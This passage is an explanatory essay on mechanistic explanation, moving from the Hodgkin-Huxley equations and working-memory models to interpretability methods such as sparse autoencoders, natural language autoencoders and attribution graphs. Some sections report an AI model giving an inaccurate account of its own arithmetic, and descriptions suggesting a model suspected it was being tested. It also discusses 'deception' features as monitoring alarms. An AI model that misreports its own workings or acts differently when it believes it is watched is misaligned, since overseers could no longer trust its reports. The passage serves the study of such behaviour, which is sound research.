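Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the shape of the impulse, its speed along the fibre, the threshold for starting one, and the period afterwards when the cell is harder to excite. But they wrote that the equations were only "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability".

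Craver argues that this was more than modesty, because Hodgkin and Huxley gave reasons. They thought that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. For sodium, they could have used one variable instead of m and h, but found the curves easier to fit with two. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later remarked that a table of numbers could have replaced their formulas for conductance.

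They did imagine a possible mechanism, in which sodium can pass only when three particles have moved into position and a fourth isn't blocking the flow. If each of the three has a probability m of being in position, and the fourth has a probability h of not blocking, the probability that sodium can pass is m × m × m × h. The fourth power of n can stand for four particles in the same way. But they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism".

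They could still explain part of the impulse. They knew that ions flow through the membrane when it becomes more permeable, and that this flow changes the voltage. But they could not explain how a change in voltage makes the membrane more permeable.

In the following decade Clay Armstrong and Bertil Hille proposed that ions pass through protein pores with gates, which they called channels. At first other scientists treated "channel" as a filler term. Hille recalled that at meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent biophysicists would ask anyone who used the word to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Later findings gave it some:

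| Finding | What it added |
|---|---|
| Tetrodotoxin, a poison, blocks sodium but not potassium | The two ions cross the membrane by separate routes |
| A small amount of charge moves within the membrane as sodium channels open | A charged part of the channel moves when the voltage changes |
| Biochemists isolated the channels and determined their sequences | Channels are proteins with known components |
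| Researchers recorded the current through one channel at a time | Individual channels open and close |
| Changes to chosen sections of the protein alter the channel's behaviour | Particular sections do particular jobs |
| Crystals and X-rays showed how the protein folds | The parts have the positions and shapes that their jobs require |

These findings let biologists answer questions that they couldn't answer from the equation alone. For example, a ball of protein on a chain plugs the sodium channel shortly after it opens. Cutting the chain would stop the channel from closing this way. The 1952 equation doesn't represent the chain, so a modeller using it could only measure the altered cell and adjust h to fit.

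Craver acknowledges that parts of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations match features of the ion channels, but he calls the fit imperfect and fortuitous, which would mean it isn't evidence that they had discovered the mechanism. The potassium channel turned out to have four similar sections that respond to voltage, which matches the n⁴ in their potassium equation. The sodium channel also has four, but their sodium equation uses m³.

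### Change the part, then change the behaviour

Craver expects a real part, unlike a useful fiction, to have stable properties and to exist under the conditions the explanation is about. Researchers should be able to detect it by several independent methods and use it to change other things. It must also matter to the phenomenon, which they can test by changing the part to see whether the phenomenon changes, and by changing the phenomenon to see whether the part does.

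Researchers first change the part and see whether the behaviour changes. A drug that disables sodium channels prevents the rapid rise in voltage. Then they change the behaviour and see whether the part changes. When they set off an impulse by injecting current into the cell, the conductance of the channels changes. This test excludes things that merely accompany the phenomenon, such as a rooster's crowing at dawn, since silencing the rooster doesn't delay the dawn.

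Baddeley and colleagues did the first half of this test on inner speech. They had people repeat a word aloud while alternating between adding and subtracting, and repeating the word slowed them down. For the other half, an experimenter could ask people to start alternating and check whether they talk to themselves more, perhaps by recording faint activity in the muscles used for speech.

The second half has a known difficulty. In an ordinary experiment on causes, the researcher changes the cause without affecting the result by any other route. That isn't possible here, because a nerve impulse partly consists of the channels opening. Injecting current changes the voltage that opens the channels, which alters the part and the whole together, so the researcher can't conclude that the impulse acted on the channels. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed". Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation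 in Psychology*, notes that Craver's account requires "ideal" interventions, which seem conceptually impossible in these cases. He has worked with Craver and Stuart Glennan on a revised version.

The two experiments can show that a part and a behaviour vary together, but this isn't always enough to show that the part helps produce the behaviour in the way the model claims. Stopping the shopper's heart would stop her adding, and hard sums may make her heart beat faster, yet her heart isn't part of how she adds. Smaller, more specific changes can help show which parts are. If she has just climbed some stairs, her heart beats faster but she can probably still add, whereas slightly disturbing her inner speech might make her lose the carried 1. Changes this precise are often impossible in people, though researchers can make them in artificial neural networks.

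### Where something happens and how it happens

Psychologists often use brain scans to look for the parts of a psychological model. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a sign of oxygen use, which rises and falls with the activity of neurons. If a scan showed one area becoming more active whenever the shopper added while talking, psychologists would know where to look for the mechanism. They still wouldn't know what the area receives, what it does with that input, or how the result changes what she says.

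Researchers can learn more from a brain scan if they start with competing models. *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Povich, 2015) describes a study in which Tyler Davis, Bradley Love and Alison Preston compared two models of how people learn categories. ALCOVE stores every example separately, while SUSTAIN groups examples into clusters. Both models already predicted people's behaviour well.

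Participants saw drawings of beetles and decided whether each lived in hole A or hole B, then learned whether they were right. Six of the eight beetles followed a simple rule, such as "thick legs live in A and thin legs in B". The other two were exceptions. SUSTAIN predicts that people will recognise the exceptions more strongly than the other beetles, while ALCOVE predicts no such advantage. Both predict that exceptions produce larger errors, which shrink as people learn.

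The researchers used each model to calculate how strong recognition and error should be on every trial. They adjusted these numbers for the delay before blood flow responds to neural activity, then looked for brain areas where the scanner signal rose and fell with them. In the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, the signal matched SUSTAIN's predictions for both recognition and error, but matched ALCOVE's only for error.

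Povich concludes that the study provides more support for SUSTAIN. The study offers some evidence of how people learn the categories as well as where, because the models store the beetles differently. But a statistically significant match for one model and not for the other doesn't by itself show that the first fits better. A third model might produce the same pattern. The researchers also did not change anything in the brain, so the activity could accompany category learning without contributing to it.

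### Does psychology need this step?

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into smaller functions, without describing the structures that perform them. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011) that these functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, and that they become full explanations only when someone supplies the missing structures. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini also concludes that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

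One of their reasons is that functions and structures constrain each other. If a theorist is right that people store beliefs and desires separately, something in the brain must be able to tell the two apart and treat them differently. In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf thinks this example shows how weak the constraint is. A brain could keep beliefs and desires in two separate stores, or mix them in one store and tag each kind differently. The psychological model would be correct either way.

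Weiskopf admits that most current psychological models have gaps, but he denies that only neuroscience can fill them. A psychologist can make a model more complete by specifying what information each part uses, what form that information takes, and how the part processes it. Explaining how the brain carries out those steps is a separate task. If every explanation needed a lower-level explanation, he argues, neuroscience would be as incomplete as psychology. People can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it, without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang.

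His best example is the phonological loop. People find it harder to remember "man, cat, map, cab, can" than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", because the first list's words sound alike. Similar meanings don't cause this difficulty, which suggests that the loop stores sounds. Hearing speech in an unfamiliar language disrupts people's memory for digits they are reading, even though they have no reason to listen. When people repeat a word aloud while reading a list, words that sound alike are no harder to remember than other words, as one would expect if people need inner speech to turn written words into sounds. Psychologists can therefore detect and manipulate the loop in several ways without knowing where it is in the brain.

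The evidence for the central executive is weaker by the same standard. Psychologists usually occupy it with demanding tasks such as counting backwards, which also require speech, memory and arithmetic. They have no manipulation that affects the executive in a specific and predictable way while leaving the rest of working memory alone, as using similar-sounding words does for the loop. So even if Weiskopf is right that psychologists can establish from behaviour alone that a part exists, they have done this much more convincingly for the loop than for the executive.

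Weiskopf also argues that a model can explain something even if some of its parts are fictional. JIM, a model of how people recognise objects, uses "fast enabling links" to make separate units fire at the same time. The links work at unlimited speed, which is physically impossible. Distant groups of neurons do sometimes fire together, so Weiskopf thinks the links capture something true about the brain although no such links exist. Povich replies that the links are needed to run the model but don't explain anything. On his view, they mark a gap in the explanation, and they are useful because they lead researchers to ask how real neurons could synchronise without also exciting one another. Povich has the stronger case, because JIM can't explain synchrony with a link that could not exist, though it may still explain how people combine simple shapes into an object.

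Povich also answers the argument that requiring real parts leads to endless explanations, all the way down to physics. He says researchers can identify what performs a function without explaining how that thing works. He adds that knowing the parts lets them answer more questions about what would happen if something changed. For example, a purely psychological model of categories doesn't predict which mistakes people would make after damage to the hippocampus.

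Yet Povich concedes that Piccinini and Craver may have gone too far in calling all functional analyses sketches. An analysis that describes the relevant features of a mechanism well enough may be complete enough for its purpose, even in psychological vocabulary. He suggests they might do better to say that functional analyses describe how something could work, and that researchers often look for the mechanism to confirm them. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure doesn't make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation, but argues that its use of the structure of tasks might make it one.

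In practice the two sides differ less than this suggests, because Weiskopf allows evidence from the brain to count for or against a psychological model. Psychologists need this evidence most when two models fit behaviour equally well, as SUSTAIN and ALCOVE did. They can reasonably prefer a model that clearly predicts behaviour better than its rivals before anyone has found its parts in the brain.

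### Is there an executive in the brain?

In 1993, Allport argued that a general-purpose, undifferentiated central executive was highly implausible, partly because no single brain region is active in all the work that psychologists assign to it. When people deliberately shift their attention, activity increases in areas scattered across the brain, including the parietal cortex near the top and back of the head and a part of the thalamus deep inside the brain. Preparing for a task involves various areas of the prefrontal cortex.

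Later researchers pointed to the prefrontal cortex as the executive because its many connections would let it influence the rest of the brain. Stinson objected in 2009 that having such connections doesn't make something a controller, even though a controller would need them. A telephone exchange, for example, is connected to every house in a town but doesn't control what the residents do. She argued that psychologists could use the connections to identify the prefrontal cortex as the executive only if they already had a reason to believe that the brain contains one.

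Buehler replies in *The Central Executive System* that behavioural experiments provide this reason, and that the prefrontal cortex is then the most plausible place for at least part of the system. He also cites cooling experiments, which are better evidence than connections. When researchers cooled the prefrontal cortex of cats, which reduces its activity, other areas responded more strongly to sights and sounds. Cooling it in monkeys reduced activity in a visual area and made the animals worse at remembering what they had seen. These interventions show that the prefrontal cortex affects what happens elsewhere, which a scan alone could not show.

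Buehler also denies that an executive must occupy one well-defined place. Vision scientists use behaviour and computer models to explain much of how people see objects, although they know little about how the brain carries out the later stages. He is right that a system can be spread out and still be real, and Piccinini and Craver also allow a mechanism's parts to be widely distributed. Allport's evidence therefore doesn't rule out every kind of executive, but it does count against an undifferentiated one.

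The cooling experiments don't show whether there is one executive or several independent processes that use neighbouring areas, since cooling a large region would disrupt them all. The experiments also don't show how the prefrontal cortex does what Buehler attributes to it. He says it "modulates" activity in other areas, but "modulates" is a filler term until someone can explain what makes the prefrontal cortex strengthen one signal and weaken another.

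## Test the labels given to features in neural networks

A programmer can use a word in place of a missing explanation as easily as a brain scientist can with "modulates". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his example of a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

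In another of his examples, which *Truly Part of You* repeats, a program links the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND to represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind. If someone renames the second symbol "G1073", the program contains only the information that HAPPINESS is a G1073, because the rest of the meaning came from the reader.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, work in the opposite direction. They find a part that already exists, usually identified only by a number, and then give it a name such as "Paris" or "deception". This makes McDermott's test easy to apply. We can replace the name with the original number, list what researchers have observed about the part, and check how much of the name those observations support.

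The word "feature" can make this harder. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for a component inside the network and for the property that the component represents. "The Paris feature" can mean a pattern of activity or the property of being about Paris. Someone who has found the pattern still has to show that it represents the property.

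### How a feature gets its name

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list contains 2,304 numbers. Single units, the individual positions in this list, are often uninformative because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and using only a few features at a time.

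A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for these directions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each z is the strength with which that feature fires. Most of the z's are zero. The full set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary, and for Gemma-2-2B the researchers used one with 73,728 directions. A standard autoencoder learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

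(distance between x and the rebuilt x)² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (−1, 1.74), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 1, 3 and 1, or 0, 2 and 0. The strengths add up to 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favors the second, in which only one feature fires.

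This preference rests on an assumption that the simplest description of an activation is also the one the model uses. Nothing in the formula rewards directions that people can understand, either, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Someone has to add the names afterwards, and because a dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, researchers usually leave this to a language model:

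1. They run many texts through the model and record where the feature fires.
2. They show a language model some of the examples, typically the strongest, and ask what they have in common. Its answer becomes the label.
3. They give a language model the label and further examples, and ask it to identify the ones on which the feature fires.

The label's score is the share of correct answers in the last step. In an early version of this procedure, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a model predicted how strongly a neuron would respond to each word. The researchers warned that a label could score well even if it described only something correlated with what the neuron does.

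### A feature called "Paris"

Suppose a language model has labeled feature 4093 "Paris" because the 20 texts that activate it most strongly all mention the city. Researchers then test the label on 10,000 texts, 100 of which mention Paris.

| | Mentions Paris | Doesn't mention Paris | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

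The feature fires on 90 of the 100 texts about Paris, or 90 per cent. But it fires on 300 texts in all, so only 30 per cent of the texts it fires on are about Paris. Measuring agreement across all the texts hides this problem, because the feature and the label agree on 9,780 of them, or 97.8 per cent. A feature that never fired would agree with the label on even more, 9,900.

The score also depends on which examples the researchers use. A common measure is the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen example on which the feature fires above one on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. If the scorer expects the feature to fire whenever a text mentions Paris, the label scores almost 1 on the strongest examples but about 0.65 on a random selection from all 300 texts.

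A better label might fit the other 210 texts. Suppose 180 of them mention other places in France. The label "French places" would then be right for 270 of the 300 texts, or 90 per cent. But if 400 of the 10,000 texts mention a French place, the feature responds to only 270 of those, or about 68 per cent. The broader label is right more often, but the feature misses more of the texts that the label describes. Researchers would also have to check the new label on new texts, because they chose it after seeing these.

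The ten missed texts about Paris may be due to feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For instance, a feature for fashion shows in Paris might fire instead of the one for Paris.

Mistakes like these matter more for a label like "deception", because people may want to use the feature as an alarm. Suppose a "deception" feature has the same rates as feature 4093, and 100 out of a million texts are deceptive. It would catch 90 of them but also fire on 21,210 harmless texts, so fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be correct. The feature might also fire on novels about confidence tricksters and fail to fire when the model itself deceives a user. To distinguish a feature for deception from one for the topic of deception, a researcher needs to test it on honest texts about deception and deceptive texts that never mention it.

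### Turning the feature off and on

Even a label that fitted all 10,000 texts would only describe when the feature fires. The network might not use the feature for anything. Researchers can check by changing the feature's strength while the model runs, which they call steering.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" fired before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the standard that other methods should meet, because the researchers could use the label to predict a specific change that might not have happened. They caution that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, although the changed answer came from the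 model itself.

For feature 4093, the label "Paris" predicts that removing the feature will damage answers about Paris and leave other answers alone. Here are some invented results for 100 questions of each kind:

| Questions about | Correct before | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 95 | 41 |
| Other French cities | 93 | 48 |
| Capitals of other countries | 96 | 95 |
| Arithmetic | 90 | 90 |

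These results would support "French places" over "Paris". Without the second row, they would have seemed to confirm the original label. The last two rows are needed to rule out the possibility that removing the feature simply damaged the model.

Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, because the model might not use the feature or other features might carry the same information. Amplifying a feature far above its normal range can mislead in the opposite way, because it may produce effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. Researchers should therefore try several strengths and compare the results with those of a change of the same size in a random direction.

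### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a good score shows that a feature reflects something the network has learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and replaced the parameters with random values. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

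The labels for the random networks often scored about as well as those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scoring method was working, because scores fell close to chance when the researchers gave a model new random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent form.

If "Paris" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, even random calculations will turn it into a recognisable pattern, and the label "Paris" will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if the network had learned something more abstract. The usual scores don't detect this difference. A label that fits many different wordings is better evidence of learning than one that fits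 a single word.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, the feature directions kept their random starting values; in another, they could move only a little from those values; and in a third, the connections that determine which activations trigger each feature stayed random. The rest of each autoencoder learned as usual. If the standard tests measure how well an autoencoder has found the model's own features, these versions should have done much worse than fully trained autoencoders.

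| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fit between labels and firing | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last row, an autoencoder with partly random features supported targeted changes as well as a fully trained one, so successful steering doesn't show that training found the right features. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, a researcher may be able to find some that work in any dictionary.

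Partly random features can still learn a lot, though. In the version whose directions could move a little, each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to the start. The comparison therefore shows that the tests are too easy, but not that trained features are no better than random ones.

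The same researchers also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were common and others rare, as in real data, all four types reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth found 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, the fourth type found 99.9 per cent, while one of the others closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions, much as Hodgkin and Huxley's equation fitted the nerve impulse without identifying the channels.

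Researchers also ask whether sparse autoencoders do better than simpler methods at practical tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, led by Zhengxuan Wu and by Lewis Smith, in which the autoencoders did worse than hoped. Such results count less against any particular label than against the autoencoder as a tool, since the label "Texas" could be correct even if a simpler method detects Texas more reliably.

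### One feature or several?

The number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. If feature 4093 comes from a small dictionary, a larger one might replace it with one feature for Paris as a holiday destination and another for Paris in the news. Researchers call this feature splitting. If the first new feature fires on 60 of the texts about Paris and the second on 30, the label "Paris" fits neither, although together they fire on as many of those texts as feature 4093 did.

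Patrick Leask and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should expect such units. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true division of the body. On this view, researchers should judge a dictionary by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the model does, and different purposes may call for dictionaries of different sizes.

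This is a good defence of splitting, because researchers can choose dictionary size for a reason. It works less well when dictionaries differ because of their random starting values, which nobody chooses to suit a particular explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those values. With about 131,000 features from one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both dictionaries.

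Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activity, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. The unshared features needn't all be artefacts. If the model has more features than either dictionary can hold, each dictionary may have captured a different selection. So a dictionary without a "deception" feature doesn't show that the model lacks one, and researchers who do find such a feature should check whether it returns when they retrain the autoencoder.

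*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability between training runs among the failures of sparse autoencoders, along with feature splitting, absorption and duplication.

### Labels in whole sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method that uses no dictionary and has a language model describe each activation in ordinary English. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an approximation of the activation. The verbalizer's reward increases as the approximation gets closer to the original.

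If the two copies were trained only to rebuild activations, they could develop a code that no person could read. To prevent this, the researchers first train both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of those summaries. In the three Claude models they studied, the reconstructor could recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between activations from the finished descriptions.

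The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. When this happened, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model began writing in it, as if the model were treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

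Steering also supports some of the descriptions. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match. The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations. When the researchers shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference between the two, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time.

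The push might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan, but another experiment makes this explanation less convincing. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions, only replacing "reward" with "penalty", so that even numbers were penalized. The resulting push made the model give odd numbers much more often, and worked better than a random push.

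The descriptions can also contain information that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They asked it for a blogger's age group, a book's period or a student's native language, phrasing the question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from a few descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

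Qwen's activations may therefore have encoded these facts even though Qwen couldn't state them. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it may have inferred some of them from traces of the text in the activation. The advantage may also be limited to weaker models, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

### Does a description explain the activity?

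Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". McDermott might have asked how much of the evidence would remain if the word "thoughts" were replaced with "G0034".

Šekrst and Geld argue that successfully rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation. Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If identifying Texas were enough to rebuild the activation, either description would work. A description may also combine a useful clause with a false one. "This activity occurs with words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news" might allow a perfect reconstruction because of its first clause, whatever the activity's function.

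Researchers in MATS, a training programme in AI safety, found that descriptions need little truth for rebuilding to work. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training two versions of this kind of autoencoder on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For the first stage of training, Claude wrote ordinary descriptions of the texts for one version and was told to make every statement false for the other. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the trained autoencoders' descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

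| First trained on | Variation recovered | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 70% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 68% | 0.7% |

The false descriptions probably worked because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie. Training on only the final paragraph of each ordinary description, which deals with the end of the text, recovered 67 per cent of the variation.

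Training removes some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, the sentence disappeared early in the second stage because it took up space without helping reconstruction. But a false statement that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn to use it as a code.

Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 were much more accurate than these. About 64 per cent of their claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about people and other named things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Yet the descriptions recovered only 61 per cent of the variation, less than the small model's mostly false descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes rather than trust single claims, and to check conclusions by other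 methods.

More training doesn't solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or a plausible method for a mathematical problem, even as the rebuilding kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

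These checks mostly concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about the model are harder to check. For example, descriptions of Opus 4.6 sometimes indicated that it suspected it was being tested, although its answer didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after making the tests more realistic. Something inside the model therefore tracks the difference. Šekrst and Geld reply that it might track how artificial a prompt looks, which would produce the same results without any belief about being tested.

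The method also relies on a verbalizer that nobody has explained. The verbalizer is a copy of the entire language model, used to interpret a single activation, much as Fodor's story relied on a librarian who could understand every book. This doesn't create a regress, because nobody claims that the model contains a verbalizer and needs it in order to work. But researchers who wanted to know what an activation does now also have to find out how the verbalizer arrived at its description, and which parts of that description came from the activation.

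Some descriptions may contain nothing beyond the text the model read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a language model given only the original text matched or beat earlier methods of this kind on tasks researchers had used to test them. So those tasks couldn't show that the methods revealed anything in the model that wasn't already in the text. Bazzani and Mossing's questions are a better test, because Qwen did worse with the text.

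A more demanding test is whether descriptions help anyone predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well AI predictors could judge whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The predictors did no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, than with the transcript alone. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, without connecting them. When the edit did change the behaviour, they included an explicit statement that one caused the other only 0.6 per cent of the time. The same kinds of tools do help investigators find out what is wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

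## Test circuit explanations and measure what they leave out

A description that mentions both a concept and a behaviour still has to connect them. A circuit explanation connects them by describing how the parts of a network affect one another, so it is closer to a mechanism than a label is. It also contains more claims that could be false, because each link needs evidence as well as each part.

### From a prompt to a graph

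Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way of drawing circuits called attribution graphs. They used it on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both models, attention moves information between words, and other components called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each word. The researchers make a graph in five steps:

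1. They train a large set of features to imitate the MLPs. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, these take in what an MLP receives and try to produce what it puts out. The model with features in place of its MLPs is the substitute model.
2. They run one prompt and compare the features' output with the original's. Wherever the two differ, they add an "error node" that supplies the difference. They also copy the original model's attention on that prompt and hold it fixed.
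3. They calculate the links. The strength of a link is the activity of the sending feature multiplied by the weight of its connection to the receiving one.
4. They remove the nodes and links that matter least to the answer, and group similar features by hand.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Suppose a feature receives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from one feature, 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 from another and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.5, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold, with no inner agent needed at any step. The graph accounts for 2.2 of the 2.5, or 88 per cent.

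When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has two main paths. One uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The other uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate an answer near 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

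In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph contains no such procedure. So a model's account of its own arithmetic can be as poor a guide to its mechanism as a psychologist's "executive" is to the shopper's.

### Placeholders with a measured size

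Error nodes are placeholders, because they affect other nodes but nothing in the graph explains their activity. Ameisen and colleagues can estimate how much of a graph depends on them. Most placeholders in psychology have no such estimate. For example, nobody can say what share of the shopper's performance "the executive" leaves unexplained.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the substitute model, without error nodes, predicts the same next word or word fragment as the 18-layer model | 50% |
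| Error in imitating the MLPs of the 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Error in imitating the MLPs of Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of the important inputs that come from known nodes, in one example graph | 80% |
| Share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt, in the same graph | 61% |
| Prompts for which graphs gave "satisfying insight" into Haiku | about a quarter |

The 50 per cent figure comes from fairly hard cases, where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. The example graph has two different scores because gaps compound along a path. If the answer gets 80 per cent of its input from known features, and each of those gets 80 per cent of its input from the prompt, only 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) of the answer's input traces back to the prompt through known features.

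With its error nodes added, the substitute reproduces the original's output exactly. This is no evidence for the graph, because the researchers calculated the error nodes to make up the difference, so the outputs would match even if the graph were wrong.

A circuit explanation that does well on average can also fail on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software, using scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

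The error nodes give only a minimum for what is missing, because other gaps don't appear in them. The largest comes from treating attention as fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, which is the step a theorist would be most tempted to give to a homunculus. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something has switched a feature off.

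The fifth step, changing features in the original model, is therefore essential. Across many pairs of features, the graphs' predictions of how much one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature on the second. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. Some agreement is automatic because the researchers hold part of the network fixed while they make the change. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

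Even an incomplete graph can be useful. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* reports that a classifier can use the structure of these graphs to predict which steps in a model's written reasoning are wrong. The graphs must contain information about the errors, but a classifier could use it even if some links were false.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

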